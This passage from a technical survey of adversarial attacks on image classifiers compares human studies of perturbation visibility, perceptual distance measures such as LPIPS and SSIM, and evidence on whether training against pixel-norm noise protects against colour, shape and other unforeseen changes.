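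Sharif and colleagues also found problems with SSIM as a replacement for pixel norms. Photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for a photograph and a noisy copy of it. A slightly rotated and shifted photograph of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original, though the two looked similar.

### The smallest change a person can see

Sen and colleagues measured visibility directly, using the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until they first noticed a difference. They could step back to see the original again.

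Each participant also completed four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 of 68 participants who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all four.

If some pixel norm matched human vision, then each photograph would have a threshold r, and people would notice a change exactly when

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≥ r.

Testing every value of p separately would be impossible, so Sen and colleagues designed changes that test them all together. Eight of their ten kinds of change move a chosen set of s pixel values by the same amount, a, towards the middle of the brightness range. The norm of such a change is

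‖x′ − x‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p).

Two changes with the same s and the same a therefore have the same norm for every p. If any pixel norm correctly measured how noticeable a change is, people would notice both at the same a. The table gives the median a, in brightness levels, at which people noticed each change.

| Photograph | Values changed | Median a |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values, scattered at random | 62 |
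| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 red values, scattered at random | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colour values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | Every value in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Every value in the picture | 9.5 |

People noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than scattered ones, although both had the same norm at every strength. With 42 participants, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.0000095). The first panda comparison shows that concentrating the same number of changes in fewer pixels makes them easier to see.

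The last two rows are even harder to reconcile with a pixel norm. People noticed the change to the square sooner than the change to the whole picture, even though the whole-picture change includes the square and so, at the same a, is at least as large under any pixel norm. The square was probably easier to notice because its edges stood out against the black-and-white panda. Changing the whole picture removed those edges.

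The other two kinds of change were noise patterns made with FGSM and PGD. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, so dividing its ℓ1 norm by the number of values gives that amount. On the panda, which has 268,203 values, the median ℓ1 norm at which people noticed the noise was 1,068,581. That is about four levels per value, the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. The noise was easy to notice because people watched it grow and could return to the original, but the result still shows that a change within this budget can be visible.

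People were much less sensitive to a smooth change. On the macaw image, they noticed PGD noise at a root-mean-square strength of about 2 levels, but noticed a change to every value in the picture only at 8.5. This change moved each value up or down depending only on whether it was below or above the middle of the range. It is therefore a functional change in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense, and the result supports their argument that people overlook larger changes when equal colours change equally.

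Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM, a distance based on the activations of the network Inception-v3, and earth mover's distance (another name for Wasserstein distance). Two of these results apply only narrowly. Their earth mover's distance compared how often each brightness value occurs and ignored where brightness moved, so it differs from the distance used by Wong and colleagues. FGSM and PGD attacked Inception-v3 itself, so their noise changed that network's activations a lot. On the macaw image, the median distance at which people noticed a change was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. LPIPS normally avoids this problem by using a separate network.

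Sen and colleagues rejected every pixel norm as an exact model, but the norm with p = 3 fitted best of all the measures they tested. For each measure, they divided the size of every just-noticeable change by the size of the photograph, and looked for the measure whose results varied least, since a perfect measure would give the same number every time. The ranking is less secure than the rejections, because this method also favours measures that give small numbers throughout. Small numbers have a small spread even if they differ a lot in proportion.

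### Ranking noise by how bad it looks

A measure that fails to predict the exact threshold may still rank changes in roughly the right order. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues tested this in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019). They made 360 images by applying six attacks, each at five strengths, to twelve ImageNet photographs. In a controlled room, 18 people viewed every altered image next to its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

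The researchers compared the average ratings with the three usual pixel norms and fifteen established measures of image quality. The table gives the rank correlation for some of them. A correlation of 1 means that a measure orders the images exactly as people did, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD ("most apparent distortion") | 0.973 |
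| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.958 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| ℓ0 norm | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for adversarial images. Their data support this for the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice in the field, but hardly for ℓ2, which only MAD beat. The ℓ2 norm tied with peak signal-to-noise ratio because that measure is a logarithm of the average squared pixel difference, so it always ranks pictures of equal size exactly as the ℓ2 norm does. The ℓ∞ norm probably did poorly because it gives one badly damaged pixel the same score as equally strong noise over the whole picture.

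The ℓ2 norm did well here but failed in the study by Sen and colleagues because the two tests differ. All six of Fezza and colleagues' attacks add noise to pixel values, at strengths ranging from invisible to ruinous, and most measures can distinguish a clean picture from a ruined one. Sen and colleagues kept the changes near the threshold of visibility and varied their location and shape. The ℓ2 norm can therefore be used to rank different amounts of similar noise, but not to compare noise with a bent outline or a new colour.

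### Comparing different kinds of change

Laidlaw and colleagues made that comparison to test LPIPS. They used ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, changes to JPEG coefficients, stAdv, ReColorAdv and their own two LPIPS attacks, each at three budgets. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another picture for a second. They then said whether the two pictures were the same or different, giving about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs. When the pictures were identical, they still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, so an attack with a rate near 4% was practically invisible under these conditions.

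For each set of images, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. When LPIPS used AlexNet, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for ℓ2 distance or SSIM. Even distances from an untrained network matched people's answers better than ℓ2 distance did. This is good evidence that LPIPS can measure several kinds of change on one scale, at least for brief comparisons with the original.

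In the same data, ℓ2 noise fooled classifiers more often at a given level of visibility than any other attack except the two LPIPS attacks. At medium budgets, which the researchers chose to be about equally visible, a classifier trained on ℓ2 noise kept 41.0% accuracy against it. A classifier trained on stAdv kept 65.3% against stAdv, and one trained on ReColorAdv kept 69.3% against ReColorAdv. Each attack faced a classifier trained to resist it, so the figures also depend on how well each kind of training worked. But they don't support the idea that moving or recolouring pixels is inherently a stealthier way to fool a network.

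### Brief looks at pairs

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv by showing people an attacked picture beside its original for two seconds and asking which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, people chose the attacked picture 47.01% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Bhattad and colleagues also showed pairs briefly, and people preferred the altered picture in 47.6% of cases for cAdv, their recolouring attack, and 43.3% for tAdv, which borrows texture from another picture.

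These percentages are easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose people really spot the alteration in a share d of the pairs and guess in the rest. They then choose the altered picture with frequency

w = (1 − d)/2, so d = 1 − 2w.

The table applies this to the three results above and to the study by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, whose participants also saw pairs of pictures but had to say which one a computer had modified.

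| Attack | Study | Altered picture taken for the real one | Alteration spotted (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Bhattad and colleagues | 47.6% | 5% |
| stAdv | Xiao and colleagues | 47.0% | 6% |
| tAdv | Bhattad and colleagues | 43.3% | 13% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's method, c = 5 | Zhang, Zhang and Wischik | 31.2% | 38% |
| cAdv | Zhang, Zhang and Wischik | 16.9% | 66% |
| NCF | Zhang, Zhang and Wischik | 2.6% | 95% |

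The model is rough, because someone who notices an alteration may still prefer the altered picture, but it does show how close to invisible stAdv was in its own test. stAdv wasn't completely invisible, because the result is three percentage points below 50%, and the sampling error would be about one point if the 2,740 judgements were independent. The two results for cAdv are much harder to explain, because people spotted it in about one pair in twenty in one study and two in three in the other.

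### Six attacks on a five-point scale

Fazlija and colleagues objected that earlier studies of unrestricted attacks lacked safeguards such as attention checks and a sample size planned in advance. For SCOOTER, they collected ratings from 346 people who passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, one at a time and in random order, and rated them from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants had no time limit and usually couldn't compare an image with its original.

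Each participant saw images from only one attack. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, including the method by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, which Fazlija and colleagues call AdvPP. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel noise.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSV attack | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
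| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The gap column gives the fairest comparison of attacks, because people's ratings of real photographs also changed. Participants who had to look for AdvPP's subtle alterations became less sure of the real photographs too, and spent about eight seconds on each image instead of about six. ACA had a similar effect.

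The diffusion attacks changed images in different, visible ways. DiffAttack often made textures unnaturally smooth or garbled written text, and AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA often made the main object look abstract, and Fazlija and colleagues describe its outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

The most effective attacks also tended to be the most visible. Fazlija and colleagues report no correlation between success and imperceptibility, but the rank correlation between success rate and gap across the six attacks is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off. A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, fits the pattern. It makes its images on one group of substitute networks and uses the smallest change that fools a second group of networks. Its gap was only 1.01, but it fooled the target with just 108 of 2,966 images (3.6%).

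The study used only images that fooled the network, so success rates also affected which pictures people saw. Participants judged AdvPP on about 240 photographs and NCF on a pool of more than 2,700, so the attacks were not compared on the same photographs.

### Testing for the absence of a difference

An attacker wants people to rate altered and real pictures alike, but the usual statistical tests cannot show that they do. Researchers using these tests assume that the two average ratings are equal and look for evidence against it. Finding none may only mean that the study was too small, since a study of five people could nearly always report "no significant difference".

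An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let D be the average rating of real pictures minus that of altered ones. The researcher first sets a range of differences too small to matter, here −0.2 to 0.2, and then has to reject two hypotheses:

D ≤ −0.2 and D ≥ 0.2.

Only if the data rule out both does the attack pass.

Suppose an attack has a measured D of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.06. The result is 4.2 standard errors above the lower limit and 2.5 below the upper one. Both distances exceed the 1.65 needed at the usual 5% level, so the attack passes. In a smaller study with the same D and a standard error of 0.15, the distances would be 1.67 and 1.0, and the attack would fail because the second is too small. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either study, so a researcher who relied on it could call the attack imperceptible on the weaker data.

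Fazlija and colleagues derived the tolerance of 0.2 from their first three experiments. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants per experiment and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. These averages differed from the overall average by up to about 0.2. The tolerance therefore reflects how much ratings of real photographs vary with the choice of participants, not a measured threshold of human vision.

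The choice of tolerance did not affect the outcome. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, as did GA-DMI-FSA, and even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the tolerance. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that people noticed the changes, since a small study can fail too, but these gaps were large enough to show that they did. For the six main attacks, the p-value for the hypothesis D ≥ 0.2 was 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have found overwhelming evidence of a gap above 0.2.

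### Why the studies disagree

SCOOTER did not test stAdv, so it does not contradict Xiao and colleagues' result. It did test cAdv with the same main settings as Bhattad and colleagues, but the two studies' participants reached opposite verdicts.

The target network may explain part of this, because fooling a network trained to resist pixel noise may take larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that the sample pictures in the original papers look less heavily altered than their own. This explanation fits the HSV attack better than DiffAttack or ACA. The HSV attack tries larger and larger shifts until the label changes, so a tougher network leads to stronger colour changes. DiffAttack and ACA run for a fixed number of steps, so the target probably has less influence on how much they change a picture.

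Fazlija and colleagues tested the same images on four ordinary networks to check whether their findings depended on the target. Within each attack, they found almost no link between how real an image looked and how many of these networks it fooled. But all the images came from attacks on the hardened network, so the test can't show how visible the changes would have been in attacks designed for an ordinary network.

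Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's study suggests that a hard-to-fool target doesn't fully explain why people notice the changes. Their cAdv images fooled the ResNet-50 used to make them 93% of the time, compared with 31% for SCOOTER's hardened ResNet-50, but people still spotted cAdv in about two thirds of pairs.

Viewing conditions probably explain much of the rest. Two seconds for a pair leaves about one second for each picture, whereas SCOOTER's participants saw pictures singly and spent six to eight seconds on each. They had also studied examples of filters, odd colours and unnaturally sharp edges, and had passed a test on them. However, people who see a pair can compare the altered picture with its original, which should make alterations easier to find. More time also does not always help. SCOOTER's faster participants tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they found the task easier.

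The question participants are asked also affects the result. People asked which picture is more realistic may choose the one with richer colours, while people asked which picture a computer modified will look for faults. SCOOTER's participants knew that they were looking for modified images, so their ratings show what alert viewers can detect. People with no reason to be suspicious would probably notice less.

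Despite these differences, SCOOTER and the study by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik both found that, of the attacks they share, AdvPP was the hardest to spot, followed by cAdv and then NCF. This order is more reliable than any single percentage because it held under two different study designs.

### Replacing people with a metric

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so a program that predicted their answers would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about this than the LPIPS results suggest. They compared their participants' ratings with fifteen measures that score an altered picture against its original, including LPIPS, SSIM and the newer TOPIQ, which is based on a neural network. They calculated the rank correlation separately for each attack, and the table shows the best measure for each. The number of ratings per image is the total number of ratings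 divided by the number of images rated.

| Attack | Ratings per image | Best of 15 measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSV attack | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | 1.7 | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 |

The HSV attack was the only one for which any measure exceeded 0.3. For NCF, the best of the fifteen measures was the one equivalent to the ℓ2 norm.

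These figures are consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.94, which was calculated from averages for whole sets of images. Suppose three attacks have average LPIPS distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and people notice the changes in 10%, 30% and 50% of their images. The averages correlate perfectly, but we can't tell from them which images people noticed within each set. LPIPS could therefore be a good guide to how visible an attack is on average, even if it poorly predicts whether people will notice the changes in a particular image.

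The two studies also tested different things. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants had just seen both the picture and its original, whereas SCOOTER's participants judged one picture on its own. A distance measure like LPIPS compares a picture with its original, so it can understate how suspicious the picture looks. For example, a small patch of purple on a face is only a slight change from the original but looks obviously wrong.

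Noise in the ratings probably lowered some of the correlations too. NCF's images had fewer than two ratings each on average, so one person's opinion could decide an image's score. Every image in Fezza and colleagues' study had 18 ratings, and the correlations there were above 0.9. But sparse data can't explain the result for AdvPP, which had the most ratings per image and the lowest correlation in the table.

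Fazlija and colleagues also tried measures that compare whole sets of images, and these produced almost the reverse of people's ranking of the attacks. NCF, which people found easiest to spot, came first overall, and AdvPP came fifth of six. On one of these measures, the Fréchet distance (the calculation behind FID), NCF scored 147 and AdvPP 1,865, where lower is better. This comparison is biased against AdvPP, because the Fréchet distance tends to come out too high for small sets and NCF had more than ten times as many images. Across the six attacks, the score falls almost steadily as the number of images rises. Set size may therefore explain part of the disagreement with people's judgements.

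They had more success with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which rated each picture on the same scale as the participants.

| Images | GPT-4o's mean rating | Correctly identified as real or modified |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| HSV attack | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4% |

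GPT-4o classified most altered images from four of the attacks as modified, but it classified most of AdvPP's as real, although people on average rated them as modified. A low rating from the model therefore suggests that people will notice an attack, but they may still notice one that the model rates highly. Screening all 2,966 images with the model would cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a study with people, so a researcher could use it to discard obvious failures before paying participants to judge the rest.

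## Whether robustness to pixel noise protects against other changes

If networks trained to resist pixel noise also resisted changes to shape and colour, the choice of measure would matter much less. Defenders could train with a pixel norm, which is exact and easy to compute, and be protected against the other changes too. The earliest experiments suggested that the protection doesn't carry over, but later ones found that some of it does.

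### The first tests

In 2018 Hosseini and Poovendran tested their colour shifts on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, then one of the best defences available. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. An ordinary VGG16 scored 5.7% under the same attack, so training on pixel noise made almost no difference. But the attack could use any hue and had up to 1,000 tries per picture, so the result shows that the network had little protection against large colour changes, not how accurate it would be under small ones.

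Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test with stAdv. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled networks trained against PGD.

| Network | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner's attack | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST, network B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, network C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
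| CIFAR-10, larger network | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

In these comparisons, stAdv succeeded 2 to 17 times as often as the pixel attack, except on network C, where it succeeded 29 times as often as Carlini and Wagner's attack. It also fooled networks trained on FGSM images, or on images made against several other networks, 29% to 50% of the time.

The comparison favours stAdv, because the pixel attacks had a limit on how much they could change each pixel (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10) and stAdv had no limit. Nobody checked that the attacks' changes were equally visible, so stAdv may have succeeded more often partly because it changed the pictures more.

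The pixel attacks' success rates were also suspiciously low. PGD had fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on 54% of images at the same budget, compared with 14% to 23% here. Xiao and colleagues may have made their images on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones, which is a much weaker test. If so, the drop in stAdv's success rate from about 99% on undefended CIFAR-10 networks to between 32% and 49% on defended ones isn't good evidence of protection either, because the images may have transferred badly from one network to another.

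### Attacks of similar visibility

Laidlaw and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2020. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 in several ways and tested each against five attacks. They used their study with people to set limits on how much each attack could change an image. Participants noticed the change in 11% to 17% of pairs for four of the attacks and in 42% for the fifth, ReColorAdv.

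The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the share of pictures that a network labels correctly under all five attacks, as if the attacker could try each one and keep whichever worked. The last row is for perceptual adversarial training, which uses none of the five attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | stAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
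| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| stAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

Training on ℓ2 pixel noise gave some protection against other changes, raising accuracy under stAdv from zero to 22.8% and under ReColorAdv from 2.4% to 31.2%. Training on stAdv or ReColorAdv gave very little protection against pixel noise. Accuracy under either kind of noise was below 3% for the network trained on stAdv and near zero for the one trained on ReColorAdv. ℓ2 noise is therefore the best choice for a defender who can train on only one of these four attacks.

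The ReColorAdv results are compatible with those of Hosseini and Poovendran. ReColorAdv could move each colour only a limited distance, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts could turn a red car green. Training on noise seems to help against modest recolouring but not against drastic changes.

Robustness to noise bounded in one pixel norm doesn't guarantee robustness to noise bounded in another. The network trained on ℓ∞ noise kept only 3.7% accuracy under ℓ2 noise, but the network trained on ℓ2 noise kept 46.1% under ℓ∞ noise. The budgets help explain the difference. The ℓ∞ budget was 4 levels per value, and changing all 150,528 values of a photograph by 4 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 1,552 levels, not far above the ℓ2 budget of 1,200. Training on ℓ2 noise therefore covers changes of nearly that size. But an ℓ2 attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer values. Moving 400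 values by 60 levels each uses the whole ℓ2 budget, and each of those values changes by fifteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the pixel norm in Mądry and colleagues' method with LPIPS, the distance based on a network's activations. The trainer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε of L(f(x̃), y) ],

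where d is the LPIPS distance between the original x and the attacked image x̃, f is the network, y is the correct label and L is the loss. Because LPIPS puts different kinds of change on one scale, a single budget can cover some bent, recoloured and noisy pictures.

The full Lagrangian attack, LPA, is too slow to repeat at every training step. Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that runs one search instead of five, raising the penalty weight λ from 1 to 10 during the search, and skips the final step that brings images back inside the budget. The distance can be computed with the network being trained or with a separate AlexNet. The results in the table above use the network being trained. Using AlexNet gave 25.5% accuracy against all five attacks.

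The perceptual network's 32.5% is more than two and a half times the best result from training on noise, mostly because it does better against stAdv and ReColorAdv. Against ℓ∞ noise, it is about eleven points less accurate than a network trained on that noise. It also labels only 72.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 75.3% after ℓ2 training, 81.7% after ℓ∞ training and 89.1% after ordinary training. It still fails almost completely against the full LPA attack.

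The method needs moderately more computation than PGD training. With ten attack steps, PGD makes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the network for each picture. The fast version of LPA makes 21 forward and 11 backward passes if it measures distances with the network being trained, or 31 and 21 if it uses a separate AlexNet. To save time and protect accuracy on unaltered pictures, training attacks only pictures that the network already labels correctly. It still took about five days on four graphics processors for ImageNet-100, and 12 hours on one for CIFAR-10.

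Robustness to other changes depends heavily on how large the training attacks are. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with a nominal budget of 0.5 gave 21.9% accuracy against four attacks combined. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the step that keeps images strictly within that budget, accuracy fell to 5.8%. Many of the useful training images must therefore have been outside the stated limit. LPIPS allows training on many kinds of change at once, but the training still has to include changes nearly as large as the attacker's.

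### Training on the attack itself

A defender who knows the attack can train a network on it. Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on original pictures and on copies with random shifts in hue and saturation. Its accuracy under their attack was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 93.6% to 89.9%. They warned that the network had probably not learned to recognise objects more generally, and that other changes that leave the object recognisable would still fool it.

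Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments support that warning. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on stAdv kept 53.9% accuracy under stAdv. Doubling the training budget raised this to 76.1%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise stayed at or below 0.5%. A network trained on ReColorAdv with a doubled budget had 81.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 0.3% under stAdv.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) tests two ways of training on several attacks at once. Both run every attack on each training image. The "avg" version then trains on all the resulting images, while the "max" version trains only on the one with the highest loss, which matches an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. Both versions multiply the computation needed to generate attacks by the number of attacks.

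In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the combined training usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with networks trained and tested on a single attack. The increase was much larger on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together seemed to resist all three but kept only 52% accuracy against attacks that did not use gradients. Training had made the network's gradients misleading for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without making it robust to them.

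Laidlaw and colleagues compared these methods with their own on CIFAR-10. The four attacks in the table are ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, stAdv and ReColorAdv.

| Training | Unaltered | All four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| One of the four, chosen at random each time | 85.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All four ("avg") | 86.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Worst of the four ("max") | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
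| Perceptual, using the network's own distances | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, using AlexNet's distances | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training with the network's own distances was only half a percentage point more accurate than "max" training against the four attacks, and slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures. Its main advantages were that it took about a quarter of the time and didn't require knowing the attacks in advance. The AlexNet version did better with a budget of 1.0, but with a budget of 0.7 its accuracy against the four attacks was 16.7%, below that of "max" training.

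### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some tasks no amount of training can give robustness to two kinds of change at once. Their task has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and d weak features. Every weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, centred very slightly above zero for one class and below it for the other, at a distance

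η = α/√d,

where α is a constant.

If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. Each weak feature is of little use alone, but their sum averages +200 or −200, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time. A classifier can therefore rely on either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones.

An ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each feature by up to 0.04, barely affects the strong feature but can shift the sum of the 10,000 weak features by 400, enough to turn +200 into −200. An ℓ1 attacker, whose changes may add up to at most 2, can shift that sum by only 2 but can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists only the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses the weak features resists only the ℓ1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier for this data has an average error over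 the two attacks of at least one half, no better than giving every input the same label.

A similar result holds for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. Suppose the features form a grid, like pixels, and moving the image can put the strong feature in any of N positions. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier can resist this movement by ignoring those positions, but then it depends on the weak features, which noise can reverse. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

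Tramèr and Boneh stress that their task is far simpler than real data, so their result doesn't prove that photographs involve the same conflict. They treat the task as a model of how networks behave when relying on superficial statistics, and it fits the losses they measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People recognise pictures after both kinds of change, so a classifier that used the same features as people would presumably not face the conflict.

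An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half the noise budget and half the rotation budget. For a linear classifier, mixing two pixel norms gains nothing, because the mixture's effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate effects and can't exceed the larger one. But mixing noise with rotation can do more harm than either alone, and Tramèr and Boneh saw the same difference in neural networks. A defence that passes separate tests for noise and rotation may therefore fail when an attacker combines them.

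### Attacks that the defender has not seen

Defenders can train on any fixed list of attacks, so *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark whose attacks defenders are asked not to use in training. The six attacks are ℓ1 noise, a smoothed version of stAdv, changes to JPEG coefficients, and artificial fog, snow and striped texture, each adjusted to cause as many errors as possible.

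Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network with the best that adversarial training on the same attack achieved:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies at those budgets).

If a network's six accuracies against an attack add up to 150 and the best accuracies add up to 300, its score for that attack is 50. The final result is the average score over the six attacks. The table gives some of the results on ImageNet-100, with budgets in brightness levels.

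| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ (16) and ℓ2 (4,800) together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

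Kang and colleagues emphasise that ℓ∞ training with a larger budget improves the ℓ∞ score but makes the network worse against unforeseen attacks. A test that used only ℓ∞ noise would rank the network trained with a budget of 16 above the one trained with a budget of 4, although the latter is more robust to the six other attacks. But the decline starts above a budget of 8, and at the usual ImageNet budget of 4, training on noise tripled the average score. The benchmark also slightly favours pixel-norm training, because ℓ1 noise is itself limited by a pixel norm.

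In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published a larger version under the same title, with eight attacks that are not limited by a pixel norm. They kept the stAdv variant, snow, striped texture and JPEG changes, and added wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, blocky pixels and bars with shifted colours. Many of these are easy to see, and a human study checked only that the images kept their meaning. The score is now the average accuracy over the eight attacks on the full ImageNet.

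| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞ noise, 4/255 | Average, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to pixel noise and robustness to other changes are correlated but distinct. Training on noise helped the ResNet-50 considerably. But ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with no adversarial training, did better on the eight attacks than either ResNet-50 trained on noise, even though ℓ∞ noise fooled it every time. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures, had the highest average of all.

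Models with similar average robustness can have different weaknesses. The hardened ViT-base, a vision transformer, kept 52.6% accuracy against JPEG changes, compared with 14.3% for DINOv2. DINOv2 did better against coloured polygons (46.2% compared with 8.1%) and bent pictures (42.6% compared with 26.3%). Training on noise seems to help most with changes that resemble noise, such as altered JPEG coefficients.

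Perceptual training had a smaller advantage on the benchmark, where other researchers chose the attacks, than in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on a pixel norm. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, its average accuracy against attacks absent from training was 46.4%, compared with 31.5% for ℓ2 training. Adding a penalty that discourages variation in the network's high-level features raised perceptual training's benchmark score to 29.5%.

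Methods that need less computation also helped. On CIFAR-10, PixMix, which blends training pictures with patterned images, scored 15.0% alone, and ℓ∞ training at 4/255 scored 37.3%. Combining them raised the score to 45.1% and gave better accuracy on unaltered pictures than ℓ∞ training alone. A method that learns to generate noise for several pixel norms scored 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with a pixel-norm baseline of 21.4%, but a network of the same type trained on ℓ2 noise scored 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

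### Evidence that protection carries over

Mangal and colleagues say that better pixel-norm robustness can also improve robustness to other changes, and cite two papers for it. One of them is weak support. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) attacks pictures in two ways: by adding pixel noise, and by changing the numbers from which a generative model produces the picture. It reports that training on noise gives no robustness to the generative attack, and that training on the generative attack gives none to noise. Its own method trains on both by minimising the sum over all pictures of

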